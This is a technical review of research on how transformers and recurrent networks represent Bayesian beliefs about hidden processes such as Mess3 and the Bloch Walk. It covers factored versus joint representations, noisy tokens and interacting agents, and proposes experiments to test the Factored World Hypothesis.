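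The constrained beliefs also form a fractal, so a fractal appearance is weak evidence that a network has carried out Bayes' rule. The exact positions of the points are stronger evidence. Both the constrained and exact beliefs vary in two dimensions, so counting dimensions can't distinguish them.

### One process, counts from 1 to 6

Piotrowski and colleagues published the explained variance of the activations for four parameter settings. The table gives the shares of the first four principal components at the final layer, and the effective dimension at 95% at the final layer and just after attention.

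| α | x | Shares of components 1 to 4, final layer | Effective dimension, final layer | Effective dimension, after attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.15 | 96.2%, 2.1%, 1.2%, 0.2% | 1 | 3 |
| 0.6 | 0.15 | 49.5%, 27.3%, 21.3%, 0.9% | 3 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 65.0%, 20.9%, 11.0%, 0.7% | 3 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 46.0%, 25.0%, 17.6%, 3.3% | 6 | 5 |

The beliefs vary in two dimensions in every row, but none of the counts is 2. The top row is the oddest, because a single component accounts for 96% of the variance. That component can't be an undistorted copy of the beliefs. Mess3 is symmetric in its three states, so its beliefs vary equally in every direction of the triangle, and principal component analysis of the beliefs themselves would give two components with 50% of the variance each.

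Piotrowski and colleagues don't identify the large component. One candidate is the position in the sequence, since the network learns a vector for each position and adds it to the stream regardless of the token. The beliefs may well be in the second and third components, which together account for only 3% of the variance. With α = 0.2 and x = 0.15, the tokens give very little information about the state, and knowing the last token lowers the expected loss by only 0.0005 nats, compared with about 0.0075 nats when α = 0.6 and x is the same. The beliefs in the top row hardly affect the best prediction, so small changes in the activations could be enough to represent them.

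The four networks look more alike in their variance shares than in their counts. In every row, the third component is at least five times as large as the fourth, which would fit two belief dimensions plus one other quantity. One network has a count of 1 because its largest component alone passes the 95% threshold, but at 99% its count is 3. Another has a count of 6 because the components after the third together hold 11% of the variance, so several of them are needed to reach 95%. Piotrowski and colleagues suggest that the alternating corrections at x = 0.5 may cause the extra components, but they leave the question open.

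The relative size of the components could also make comparisons between checkpoints of one network misleading. If the position vectors grew during training while the beliefs stayed the same, the effective dimension could fall even if the network lost no information about the hidden state.

### Fewer dimensions than any hidden Markov model

Mess3 has three hidden states and two belief dimensions. For data in general, Shai and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a network with minimal loss needs as many dimensions in its residual stream as the smallest generative model of the data has states. The number of dimensions then depends on which kinds of generative model are allowed.

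Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, trained networks on processes that no finite-state hidden Markov model can generate. One of them, the Bloch Walk, has four tokens. A single qubit, the smallest unit of quantum memory, can generate it. To predict it, an observer needs only a predictive vector with two free numbers, u and v, which locate a point in a disc. With the experiment's parameters, token 0 has probability 0.25 + 0.069v and token 1 has probability 0.25 − 0.069v. The probabilities of tokens 2 and 3 depend on u in the same way. If the point starts at the centre of the disc, observing a 0 moves v to 0.27. If a 2 follows, u becomes 0.27 and v changes sign, to −0.26.

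These are the updates of a generalised hidden Markov model whose matrices have negative entries. A neural network's activations can be any real numbers, so it can carry out these updates on an ordinary computer, without any physical quantum process.

The researchers trained four-layer transformers and three kinds of recurrent network, which carry a vector forward from one token to the next. For each network, they used regression to predict the points in the disc from the activations of all layers. They also used it to predict the beliefs of a conventional approximation with 64 states, one for each possible string of three tokens. The predictions of the disc were accurate for trained networks but poor for untrained ones, and the predictions of the 64-state model's beliefs were inaccurate. In the transformers and one type of recurrent network, the error for the disc fell by more than 80% in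 the first 20 to 40 of 20,000 training passes, while the fit to the 64-state model stayed poor throughout.

As in Mess3, the next-token probabilities of the Bloch Walk determine the predictive vector, so this result alone doesn't show that the networks tracked anything beyond those probabilities. A process called FRDN is a better test because its predictive vector has three free numbers, but it has only two tokens, so the next-token prediction is a single number. Like the Bloch Walk, it has no finite hidden Markov model. The transformer's activations again matched the three-dimensional geometry of the predictive vectors. The networks also learned the Moon process, which has neither a finite hidden Markov model nor a finite quantum model but needs only two free numbers.

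The regressions by Riechers and colleagues support the claim that the most compact description available is present in the activations in linear form. This is narrower than their conclusion that networks find that description. The activations could also vary in many other directions, as they do in the Mess3 networks, and only a count of the components would show how many. The result makes two dimensions the benchmark for that count in the Bloch Walk, even though every exact hidden Markov model of the process has infinitely many states.

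## Five independent hidden processes: from about a hundred dimensions to eleven

In February 2026, Shai and colleagues published experiments with networks trained on five hidden processes at once, three copies of Mess3 and two of the Bloch Walk. The processes run independently, and at every step their outputs merge into a single token.

A Mess3 factor emits one of three symbols and a Bloch Walk factor one of four, which makes 3³ × 4² = 432 combinations. Each combination has its own token. With every factor's symbols numbered from 0, the token number is

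$$x = z_1 + 3z_2 + 9z_3 + 27z_4 + 108z_5 .$$

The symbols 2, 0, 1, 3 and 2 give token 308. If the last symbol had been a 1, the token would have been 200. The input doesn't show that the two tokens differ in only one symbol. A start token brings the vocabulary to 433.

The Mess3 factors all have α = 0.6 and x = 0.15, so the probability of the symbol A is 0.26 plus 0.22 times the belief in state A. The two Bloch Walk factors also share the same setting. Their symbols 0 and 1 have probabilities 0.25 ± 0.15v, and symbols 2 and 3 have probabilities 0.25 ± 0.15u, where u and v are the coordinates of the predictive vector in its disc. Starting from the centre, a 0 changes v to 0.6. If a 2 follows, u becomes 0.6 and v becomes −0.48.

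The main network is a transformer with four layers, three attention heads per layer and a residual stream of 120 numbers. It trains on sequences of eight tokens, 25,000 sequences at a time, with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent. Shai and colleagues used no weight decay, a penalty that shrinks all weights a little at each step.

Learning the hidden structure lowers the loss surprisingly little. All 432 tokens are equally common overall, so a model that ignores the context can't get below ln 432, or 6.07 nats. Knowing one previous token lowers the best possible loss by 0.0075 nats for each Mess3 factor and 0.033 for each Bloch Walk factor, about 0.09 in total, as calculated from the parameters. More context lowers it further, but the network has to learn everything about the five processes from small differences like these.

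### What each representation would look like

The factored representation needs 10 dimensions and the joint one 242, which divide up as follows:

$$10 + 40 + 80 + 80 + 32 = 242 .$$

The first 10 directions describe single factors. Another 40 describe products of deviations from two factors' average beliefs, with four directions for each of the ten pairs. The remaining directions describe the products for three, four and five factors. When the factors are independent, these products take up extra directions without adding information.

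Many of the joint representation's 242 directions have little variance, so 135 of them are enough for 95% of the total. The factored representation is still predicted to need all ten of its directions to reach 95%, which is true only if each carries more than 5% of the variance. A measured count of 9 or 11 would therefore be only weak evidence against the factored representation, whereas the joint representation should give a count more than ten times as high.

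### The count during training

Before training, about 100 principal components account for 95% of the variance at the end of the last layer. This is expected because the network starts with 432 random token vectors, which spread over nearly all of the 120 available dimensions. The count drops below 10 early in training, then rises a little and levels off at 11.

Loss and dimension fall together until about step 1,000. The dimension then settles near the factored prediction, while the loss keeps falling slowly for the rest of training. The error of linear probes for the five factors' beliefs also keeps falling. Shai and colleagues show the trained token vectors at step 500,000, so the drop in dimension occupies roughly the first 0.2% of that run. For nearly all of training, the network improves by placing contexts more accurately within directions it already uses.

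The dimension drops below 10 before ending at 11, as the main text describes, so one figure caption that describes the fall as monotonic can't be exactly right.

The early fall in the count may come mostly from a few directions growing, rather than from the network discarding some ninety others. The count measures only shares of variance, so ten growing directions can bring it down to 10 while the random background stays unchanged, as long as together they end up with 19 times the background's variance. With no weight decay, nothing directly pushes the unused random components towards zero. A plot of the eigenvalues without normalisation would settle whether growth explains most of the fall.

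The undershoot is similarly ambiguous. If all ten belief directions are present, but each of the four for the Bloch Walks carries 20% of the variance and the six for Mess3 share the remaining 20% equally, the count at 95% is 9. The network may also have learned some factors later than others. A count over all the activations can't distinguish these cases, and Shai and colleagues don't say which factors account for the low point.

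### A plane for each factor

Shai and colleagues used the vary-one method to see how the directions divide among the factors. At the start of training, each factor's activations take up about as many dimensions as the data for all five factors combined, so the factors must share most of their directions.

By the end, the five separate counts add up to 14, compared with 12 for the combined data. The two Bloch Walk factors need four components each to reach 95%, which leaves two for each Mess3 factor. Shai and colleagues interpret the difference between 14 and 12 as a sign that the factors are approximately but not exactly orthogonal.

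The difference could also come from the threshold. In a hypothetical case, five factors lie in orthogonal subspaces and have equal total variance. Each Mess3 factor has two equal components, and each Bloch Walk factor has components of 45%, 45%, 4%, 4% and 2%. Counted separately, the factors need 2, 2, 2, 4 and 4 dimensions, which again add up to 14. But the ten large components hold 96% of the combined variance, so the combined count is only 10. Weak components that a factor needs to reach 95% of its own variance can drop out when the threshold applies to all the data together. A gap of two is therefore not strong evidence of shared directions, though a gap as large as the one at the start of training is.

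The overlap scores are more informative. For all ten pairs of factors, the overlap between the first two components of one factor and the first two of the other falls during training to well below the range for networks with random weights. The overlap between later components doesn't fall this way. The result is five nearly orthogonal planes, plus some weaker variation that isn't clearly separated by factor.

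The planes also contain the beliefs. When Shai and colleagues fitted a regression using only a factor's first two components, they recovered most of the expected pattern. They could also see the patterns in pairs of principal components without a regression. This addresses a concern from the single Mess3 network, where Emneby and colleagues found that an ordinary probe was reading from directions with almost no variance. In the five-factor network, each factor's highest-variance directions encode its belief.

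The planes could equally contain next-symbol probabilities, as could be the case in the networks trained on Mess3 or the Bloch Walk alone. Shai and colleagues acknowledge this and ask only whether the network stores the predictive information jointly or by factor.

### Why the token vectors use twelve directions

The separation already exists in the token embedding, the table of vectors that the residual stream starts from. After training, this table has about 12 non-negligible singular values. One group of its principal components separates the tokens by the first factor's hidden symbol, another by the second factor's, and so on. The table has none of this structure before training.

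The number 12 follows from the symbols. A factor's three symbols form a triangle, which has two dimensions, and four symbols form a tetrahedron, which has three. For all five factors this gives

$$3 \times 2 + 2 \times 3 = 12 .$$

A token's vector is then roughly the sum of five symbol vectors. The network starts with 432 unrelated token vectors and ends with token vectors that are close to combinations of 17 symbol vectors, since the factors have 3 + 3 + 3 + 4 + 4 = 17 symbols in total.

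The symbols of a Bloch Walk take up three dimensions, although beliefs about it vary in only two. From the centre of the disc, the four symbols move the belief to (0, 0.6), (0, −0.6), (0.6, 0) and (−0.6, 0), written as (u, v). These points are the corners of a square, which would fit in a plane. But the effect of a symbol also depends on the previous belief. If v is 0.6, a 2 or a 3 changes it to −0.48, whereas another 0 raises it to 0.88. To update v correctly, the network has to distinguish symbols 0 and 1 from symbols 2 and 3. The two pairs lie on crossing diagonals of the square, so no linear function of position in the plane can separate them. With a third dimension, a linear function can.

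This may also explain why the network settles slightly above 10. Every layer adds to the residual stream, so the third direction for each Bloch Walk symbol stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Two such directions would bring the total to 12, but one of them could easily fall below the threshold. The token's position in the sequence might also add a component. Neither explanation accounts for the fourth component that each Bloch Walk factor needs in the separate counts.

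### Does training favour the factored form?

Shai and colleagues argue that transformers have a built-in tendency towards factored representations, a claim they call the Factored World Hypothesis. The main network is a poor test of this claim because its residual stream has only 120 dimensions. That is too few for the 242-dimensional joint representation, or even for the 135 directions that carry 95% of its variance, so the low count might simply reflect a lack of space.

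The experiment with a residual stream of 480 numbers is therefore much more important, because the joint representation fits easily at that width and the curve of cumulative explained variance still follows the factored prediction. Lack of space can't explain this result. A lower loss can't explain it either, because both representations allow the same minimum loss when the factors are independent.

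There is a fairly simple explanation in the way a transformer produces its output. As *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) describes, the score for each possible token is the dot product of the network's final vector with a vector belonging to that token. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and normalises them to get probabilities. The scores are therefore log-probabilities, apart from a constant that is the same for every token. When the factors are independent, the probability of a merged token is the product of its five symbol probabilities, and its logarithm is a sum:

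$$\ln P(x) = \sum_{n=1}^{5} \ln P_n(z_n).$$

Apart from the shared constant, the logarithms for a three-symbol factor can vary in two dimensions and those for a four-symbol factor in three. The ideal scores therefore vary in at most 12 dimensions, even though the probabilities vary in 242. The network can represent the five beliefs separately because the softmax does the multiplication.

If this is right, 232 of the joint representation's directions would have no effect on the output, so there would be no loss pressure to create them. This argument is inferred from the mathematics, and Shai and colleagues don't make it. It explains why a network would end up with separate beliefs at its last layer without assuming a tendency toward separate beliefs that persists even when they predict less well. Testing for such a tendency requires data on which the joint representation predicts better, and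 adding noise to the tokens produces such data.

The result is nontrivial even given this argument, because gradient descent starts with 432 arbitrary labels and has to find which five groupings of tokens make the sum work. It does so within a small fraction of training.

### Longer contexts and a chain of dependent factors

Eight tokens is a very short context, and a longer one gives the network more precise beliefs to represent. Shai and colleagues repeated the experiment with contexts of 33 and 101 tokens, using smaller batches of 4,096 sequences because of memory limits. The longer contexts did not meaningfully change the number of dimensions the network used.

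They also removed the independence between factors. In this version the five processes form a chain, and the symbol that one process emits selects the rules for the next. The first Mess3 factor always uses the same parameters. The second and third each switch between three sets, according to the symbol of the factor before them:

| Variant | α | x | Chance of staying in the same state |
|---|---|---|---|
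| M1 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 70% |
| M2 | 0.79 | 0.11 | 78% |
| M3 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0% |

The first Bloch Walk switches between three settings in the same way, and the second between four.

These switches substantially change the update. An observer who is fairly sure of the machine's current state should expect it to stay there under M1 but to leave under M3, where the machine always changes state. A network that updated each factor from that factor's own symbol alone would often get the wrong answer.

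Separate beliefs are still enough, because each token reveals which rules applied. The starting belief is also a product. Every variant of Mess3 spends a third of its time in each state, and every variant of the Bloch Walk averages out to the centre of its disc, so the choice of variant doesn't affect the long-run averages.

The trained network's effective dimension falls to 10, and linear probes recover all five belief patterns. The low count therefore doesn't depend on the factors being independent. The result also fits the softmax argument, because the logarithm of the next-token probability is still a sum of five terms, each depending on the belief about a single factor. The terms now also depend on the preceding factor's symbol, but that affects how the output layer uses a belief and needn't add a belief dimension.

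### Recurrent networks

Recurrent networks are a useful comparison because they have to compress the past into one vector. For single processes, the architecture had made little difference. Riechers and colleagues recovered predictive vectors from the activations and compared the angles between pairs of them with the true angles. The angles agreed almost perfectly (R² of at least 0.99) both for transformers and for LSTMs, which are recurrent networks with gates that control what they keep.

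With five factors, linear probes again recover every belief pattern from every network tested, but the dimension counts are less uniform:

| Network | Width | Room for 242 dimensions? | Components for 95% of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 120 | No | 11 |
| Transformer | 480 | Yes | Close to the factored prediction |
| Simple recurrent network | 32 | No | About 10 |
| Simple recurrent network | 64 | No | About 16 |
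| Simple recurrent network | 256 | Yes | Nearer the factored than the joint prediction |
| LSTM | 32 | No | More than 10, similar to the simple network at width 64 |

The smallest simple recurrent network closely matches the transformers. In the wider one and in the LSTM, the cumulative curve has no sharp bend and the variance spreads over more directions. A network of width 64 doesn't have room for the full joint representation, but some of the extra directions could hold products of beliefs, or the network could store the separate beliefs along curved surfaces. Either would raise the count.

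Shai and colleagues leave open whether the difference comes from the course of training or from a weaker tendency to factor. The results from recurrent networks show that a mostly factored representation doesn't require attention. They also suggest that the clean count of 10 or 11 dimensions is more specific to transformers than the success of the probes would imply.

### Did the factors arrive one at a time?

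The measured number of dimensions starts at about 100, falls below 10 and settles at 11, without five separate plateaus. If a network learned the five factors in turn, the number of belief dimensions might instead rise from 2 to 4, then 6, 8 and 10.

That is weaker evidence against stepwise learning than it appears. The random directions from the start of training dominate the early count, so they could hide the first few steps. The choice of factors also makes separate steps unlikely. The three Mess3 factors have identical parameters, and learning any one of them lowers the loss by the same amount, as is also true of the two Bloch Walks. In simpler models, components of equal strength are learned at the same time, so one might expect the factors here to be learned in two groups at most.

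By the loss calculation, knowing one previous symbol lowers the loss more than four times as much for a Bloch Walk as for a Mess3 factor, so the gradient should initially favour the Bloch Walks. If their four directions grew before the six for Mess3, the count would dip below 10 and then recover, as it does. This order is only an inference. At least part of the later rise may instead come from extra directions for factors the network had already learned, since Shai and colleagues note that the Bloch Walk factors "ultimately spread out their activations across more dimensions".

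An experiment with five clearly different factors, each reducing the loss by a different amount when learned, would separate these possibilities. It should count each factor's dimensions from that factor's own activations at every checkpoint, and measure variance in absolute units so that the random background can't hide a small direction as it begins to grow.

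## Noisy tokens: when lower loss requires more dimensions

With five independent processes, the factored representation allows the same loss as the joint one while using ten dimensions instead of 242. To find out what happens when the factored representation predicts less well than the joint one, Shai and colleagues added noise to the same data. They left the processes unchanged but replaced each token with a random one with probability ε. They trained networks at eight noise levels: 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. At the highest level, about half the tokens carry no information about the processes.

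Shai and colleagues still train the transformer to minimise next-token cross-entropy, with no term that rewards or penalises extra dimensions. Any pressure to use more dimensions therefore comes from the data, which now contain patterns that separate beliefs can't capture.

### Why noise correlates beliefs about independent processes

Take two hidden bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. A token reports both of them, but with probability 0.2 the channel outputs one of the four tokens at random instead. If the bits are 00, the token 00 appears with probability 0.8 + 0.05 = 0.85. If they are anything else, it appears with probability 0.05. An observer who sees 00 should therefore hold the belief

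$$(0.85,\ 0.05,\ 0.05,\ 0.05)$$

over the states 00, 01, 10 and 11. Each bit is 0 with probability 0.9, and the product of these two marginals is

$$(0.9,\,0.1)\otimes(0.9,\,0.1) = (0.81,\ 0.09,\ 0.09,\ 0.01).$$

The correct belief assigns the state 11 five times the probability that the product belief does, because one random replacement affects both bits at once. If the observer later learns that the first bit was 1, the token must have been random. It therefore gives no information about the second bit, whose probability of being 0 drops to 0.5. The product belief would leave that probability at 0.9.

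The beliefs become correlated because the bits share the noise. If each bit had its own channel, with a 20% chance of replacing that bit with a random one, the beliefs would stay independent, and the correct belief after 00 would be exactly (0.81, 0.09, 0.09, 0.01).

The same thing happens with five processes. After a token x, the new belief is a weighted average of two beliefs, one for the case that the token was real and one for the case that it was noise:

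$$\eta' = w\,\eta_{\text{real}} + (1-w)\,\eta_{\text{noise}}, \qquad w = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,q(x)}{(1-\varepsilon)\,q(x) + \varepsilon/432}.$$

Here q(x) is the probability that the five processes would emit x, given the belief so far. If that belief is a product, $\eta_{\text{real}}$ and $\eta_{\text{noise}}$ are also products, but an average of two products usually isn't a product. After eight tokens, the belief is an average over all 2⁸ = 256 possibilities for which tokens were real.

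Noise also makes the marginals harder to compute. Suppose the two bits never change and the first token was 00. If the second token is also 00, the probability that the first bit is 0 rises to 0.993. If the second token is 01, the probability is only 0.944, although both tokens have 0 as their first bit. Because the tokens differ in the second bit, it is more likely that one of them was noise, which weakens the evidence about the first bit. A network that updated its belief about each factor using only that factor's symbol would therefore get even the marginals slightly wrong.

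### What the correlations are worth in prediction loss

The usual measure of the distance between the correct belief and the product is the relative entropy. For the two bits it is

$$0.85\ln\frac{0.85}{0.81} + 2\times 0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.09} + 0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.01} \approx 0.063 \text{ nats}.$$

Shai and colleagues show that the product of the marginals is the closest product belief by this measure. They call the gap the total correlation. For two factors, it equals the mutual information between their hidden states.

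This gap is measured over hidden states, while the network's loss is measured over tokens. A prediction is a function of the belief, and applying the same function to two beliefs can't increase the relative entropy between them. The 0.063 nats are therefore an upper limit on how much an observer's loss increases when it predicts later tokens from the product instead of the correct belief. The actual increase depends on how the bits change. If the process draws new bits at every step, the increase is zero, because the old bits don't affect later tokens. If the bits never change, predicting the next token from the product increases the loss by about 0.018 nats.

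For the five processes, the amounts are much smaller. The table gives values calculated from the parameters for a predictor that uses only the previous token. The third column shows how much loss it saves by predicting each of the five symbols separately and multiplying the probabilities. The fourth shows how much more it would save by also predicting which symbols go together.

| ε | Chance that noise replaces none of eight tokens | Saved by separate predictions (nats) | Saved in addition by joint prediction (nats) |
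|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 92% | 0.085 | 0.000002 |
| 0.05 | 66% | 0.072 | 0.00004 |
| 0.1 | 43% | 0.058 | 0.0001 |
| 0.2 | 17% | 0.036 | 0.0003 |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 0.0055 | 0.0002 |

At ε = 0.2, the reduction in loss from separate predictions is about 120 times the further reduction from the correlations. At ε = 0.5, the ratio is about 30. These ratios are a rough guide to the networks, because a longer context makes the beliefs more precise and should increase both reductions.

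Correlated beliefs account for only part of the last column. The next token also passes through the channel, so even an observer with perfectly separate beliefs should give it the probability

$$P(x) = (1-\varepsilon)\prod_{n=1}^{5} P_n(z_n) + \frac{\varepsilon}{432}.$$

Without noise, the logarithm of this probability is a sum of five terms, so the softmax can do the multiplication and the ideal scores stay within 12 dimensions. The logarithm is no longer a sum once noise is added. At ε = 0.2, a predictor that kept separate beliefs but combined them by this formula would lose only about 0.0001 of the 0.0003 nats.

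This affects how to interpret a rising dimension count. Shai and colleagues take their activations after the last layer, where the network has to produce the scores. A network could keep the beliefs separate in earlier layers and combine them only at the end, and the count after the last layer would still rise. Repeating the count after each layer would help locate the change.

### A quick fall and a slow rise

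At every noise level ε, the effective dimension first falls to about ten within hundreds of training steps. For ε up to 0.05, the final curve of cumulative explained variance differs only slightly from the noiseless one. From 0.1 upward, the curve bends less sharply, and the number of components needed to explain a large share of the variance gradually grows. Even at ε = 0.5, Shai and colleagues find that the final curve looks much more like the factored prediction than the joint one.

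The noiseless network is the control for training time. It trains on the same five processes and stays at about 11 dimensions for almost all of a long run, so training for a long time isn't enough to cause the later expansion. The extra dimensions must also lower the loss on the training data.

But the noiseless run can't separate the effect of correlations from other effects of noise, such as less reliable gradients. A closer control would add noise to each factor's symbol independently. Each factor's symbols, taken alone, would have the same statistics as in the original noise experiment, but the beliefs would stay products and the ideal scores would again be sums. If the dimension still rose, the correlations couldn't be the reason.

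The absolute reduction in loss doesn't fully explain how many dimensions the networks use. By the one-token calculation, joint prediction reduces loss less at ε = 0.5 than at 0.2, yet Shai and colleagues report that networks converge to higher dimensions as ε increases. Relative to the reduction from separate predictions, however, the reduction from joint prediction grows from about 0.8% at ε = 0.2 to 3.5% at ε = 0.5. Effective dimension is more likely to follow this ratio because it depends on shares of variance. Heavy noise weakens the ten main directions, so smaller ones account for a larger share of the variance.

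The gradual rise could also consist of many small steps. Products of two factors' beliefs span 40 directions. Because factors of the same type have identical parameters, these directions fall into three groups: 4 for the pair of Bloch Walks, 24 for pairs of a Bloch Walk and a Mess3, and 12 for pairs of Mess3 factors. By the same calculation, a direction in the first group is worth about five times as much as one in the second, which is worth about four times as much as one in the third. If networks learn directions in order of their value, the 4 should appear first, then the 24, then the 12. Counting the dimensions needed to explain 95% of the variance would probably blur or miss this sequence, because these directions carry little variance. Probing for the correlation between each pair of factors at every checkpoint could detect it.

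### A low count can still include the correlations

A network can have a count near ten without having given up any accuracy, as the two noisy bits show. After one token, the joint belief varies in three directions with equal variance, so the effective dimension is 3. Two of these directions describe the individual bits, and the third describes whether they match.

A network could instead store the two marginals and the amount by which the joint belief differs from their product. Each marginal is 0.9 or 0.1, while the difference is always 0.04 or −0.04:

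| Stored quantity | Values | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the first bit is 0 | 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.16 |
| Probability that the second bit is 0 | 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.16 |
| Difference from the product belief | 0.04 or −0.04 | 0.0016 |

These three numbers determine the joint belief exactly. But the third accounts for only 0.5% of the variance, so the effective dimension is 2 at a threshold of 95% or even 99%. A factored representation with small corrections is lossless, but it looks purely factored when we count principal components.

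This makes the result for ε up to 0.05 hard to interpret. The corrections would be tiny at those levels, so a network could have a count near ten whether it ignores the correlations or has learned them. For the same reason, a network at high noise could be predicting well even if its final curve looks more factored than joint.

Shai and colleagues describe a critical loss, which depends on ε, that a network can't get below without using more dimensions. It would be most informative to compare the network's loss with the losses of two ideal predictors, one that uses the full joint belief and one that uses only the marginals. Both losses are easy to compute for 243 joint states and eight tokens. A network whose loss fell below the marginal predictor's would have to be using the correlations, however many dimensions it had.

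The networks in the paper's main figures are also too narrow to hold the joint representation, so they could not have followed the joint curve to its end. Training the network of width 480 with ε at 0.3 or 0.5 would show how far the expansion goes when width isn't a limit.

### A preference for factoring, or the largest saving first?

Shai and colleagues take the early fall at every noise level as evidence for the Factored World Hypothesis, which describes a built-in tendency they call an inductive bias. They argue that if training only minimized loss, a model would not begin with a representation that discards useful information, particularly information it later learns. They describe the factored solution as an attractor that models reach quickly and leave "only under sustained gradient pressure".

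Shai and colleagues don't stress this conclusion equally everywhere. In one abstract on the website of ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, they write only that models gradually expand their dimension to recover accuracy, without mentioning inductive bias. Another entry for the paper on the same site keeps the original claim, so the milder wording isn't a retraction.

A simpler explanation for the order is that gradient descent changes the weights in whatever direction lowers the loss fastest at that moment, rather than choosing the finished solution with the lowest loss. In this data, learning the marginal beliefs gives nearly all of the available reduction in loss, so a network should learn them first even if it has no bias towards separate parts. Learning the correlations lowers the loss only a little further, and it takes longer because the gradient towards them is weak. Theory predicts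 the same order, with strong components before weak ones, in simpler models of in-context linear regression.

Research on other data is compatible with both explanations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes a "distributional simplicity bias", in which networks trained by stochastic gradient descent learn low-order statistics, such as the frequencies of tokens and token pairs, before patterns that involve more tokens at once. The noise experiment fits this description, because a marginal belief relates one factor's past symbols to its next symbol, whereas a correlation involves the past and next symbols of at least two factors.

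But simple patterns also tend to be more useful. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for more research on training dynamics, suggests that the bias may really be towards patterns that occur disproportionately often in the data, which in natural data happen to be ones with simple descriptions. Shai and colleagues' data can't separate these explanations either, because the factored beliefs are both simpler and far more useful than the correlations.

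Transformers can learn joint structure first when nothing else helps. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Zambianco and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on noisy inputs and tested whether they had learned a rule that also holds for clean inputs. The transformers succeeded for a selection of sparse parity functions, while LSTMs failed at even modest noise levels. A sparse parity depends on whether the number of ones among a few chosen bits is odd or even, and with random inputs, none of those bits alone gives any information about the answer. Transformers therefore aren't limited to combining separately useful parts, but they may still have a milder bias that affects the order of learning when both kinds of structure are available.

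A decisive experiment needs data in which the factored beliefs are not also what lowers the loss most. One could try data in which a correlation lowers the loss more than any single belief does, such as tokens that report only whether two machines match. But "match or no match" can itself count as a factor, so a network that learned it first would fit both explanations. Ehrlich and colleagues point out that a process can have several factorisations, and they leave open which of them a transformer tends to learn.

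A better test would keep the five processes and weaken one. At ε = 0.2, representing the correlation between the two Bloch Walks lowers the loss by about 0.00012 nats, spread over four directions. If one Mess3 factor has x = 0.31 instead of 0.15, its state changes almost at random, and each of its two belief directions lowers the loss by roughly as much as one of those four. If a bias towards factoring determines the order of learning, the network should still learn the weak factor's belief before the correlation. If the size of the reduction in loss determines the order, the network should learn both at about the same time, and it should learn the correlation first when the factor is weakened further.

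A result in favour of the bias could have another explanation. To calculate how likely it is that a token was noise, a network needs the token's probability under all five beliefs. It may therefore be unable to compute the correlations until it has learned the marginals, however much the correlations would lower the loss. That would be a real bias in the order of learning, but it would come from the steps of the computation, not from a tendency to use fewer dimensions.

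This can also be tested. At x = 1/3, the symbols of a Mess3 factor are random and carry no information about its state. Experimenters could first train a network without noise on data in which one factor has this setting, until it has learned the other four beliefs, and then change x to 0.31 and ε to 0.2 at the same step. The network would then already have the beliefs about both Bloch Walks that it needs to compute their correlation. If it still learned the weak factor's belief before the correlation, a lack of those beliefs could no longer explain the delay.

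## Interacting agents and unseen actions

The hidden processes so far ran independently or influenced one another in only one direction, as in the chain of five factors. Ehrlich and colleagues trained transformers on agents that influence one another in a loop. Each agent is an automaton with a few hidden states, and each token records every agent's action at that step.

### Transducers in a loop

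A transducer is a hidden Markov model that also receives an input at every step. *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014) extended the theory of predictive states to devices of this kind. If a transducer is in state r and receives the input x, its matrices give the probability that it emits y and moves to state r′:

$$T^{(y|x)}_{r r'} = \Pr(y,\, r' \mid x,\, r).$$

With only one possible input, this is an ordinary hidden Markov model.

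In one of Ehrlich and colleagues' loops, agent U sends an action $x_t$ to agent T, T responds with $y_t$, and U responds to that with $x_{t+1}$. Each token is the pair $(x_t, y_t)$. T is a Mess3 process with two settings. When U sends a 0, T changes state 10% of the time and emits the symbol matching its new state 85% of the time. When U sends a 1, these rates are 30% and 60%. U is a two-state process, fractal2, with a different setting for each of T's three symbols.

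*From monoliths to modules* (Boyd, Nowak and colleagues, 2025) had already shown that connecting transducers in one direction gives a joint process whose matrices are tensor products. It left loops for later work. A description of a loop must also include the action in transit from one agent to the other. Suppose T copies whatever it receives, and U repeats what it receives 90% of the time. Neither agent has any memory, but the record contains long runs of the same symbol because the action in transit carries the last symbol forward.

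The joint model therefore has to treat U's latest action, which U has chosen but the observer has not yet seen, as part of U's state. If $\tilde U^{(x|y)}$ is the matrix for this enlarged state, the matrix for the whole loop is again a tensor product, $T^{(y|x)} \otimes \tilde U^{(x|y)}$, so a product belief stays a product. The observer can tell from the token what each agent received and how it responded, so it can update the two beliefs separately even though the agents constantly influence each other. In the Mess3 and fractal2 loop, T has three states and U has four combinations of state and pending action, so the factored representation takes 2 + 3 = 5 dimensions and the joint one takes 11.

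Viewed from outside, the loop is a single process with no input. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) treats the joint record of an agent and its environment this way. Ehrlich and colleagues prove a converse, that any joint record of two sequences can be described as two transducers in a loop. At each step, the probability of both actions is the probability of one given the past, times the probability of the other given the past and the first action. But either transducer may need a very large memory, so the description saves dimensions only if both memories are small.

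### The telephone experiment

To see how the number of dimensions grows with the number of agents, Ehrlich and colleagues arranged N agents in a circle, as in the game of telephone. A hub without memory passes each agent's symbol to the next agent. Each agent is a Mess3 process with three settings, and the incoming symbol selects one of them. An agent has three states and three possible pending actions, so a belief over the nine combinations takes eight dimensions. Factored beliefs about all N agents therefore fit in 8N dimensions, and joint beliefs in $9^N - 1$.

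| Agents | Factored, 8N | Joint, $9^N - 1$ | Components for 95% of the joint beliefs' variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24 | 728 | 19 |
| 4 | 32 | 6,560 | 52 |
| 5 | 40 | 59,048 | 124 |

For three to five agents, the network's effective dimension was within one component of that of the factored beliefs. The joint beliefs needed 2.5 to 11 times as many components, which implies that the networks used about 8 components for three agents and 11 for five.

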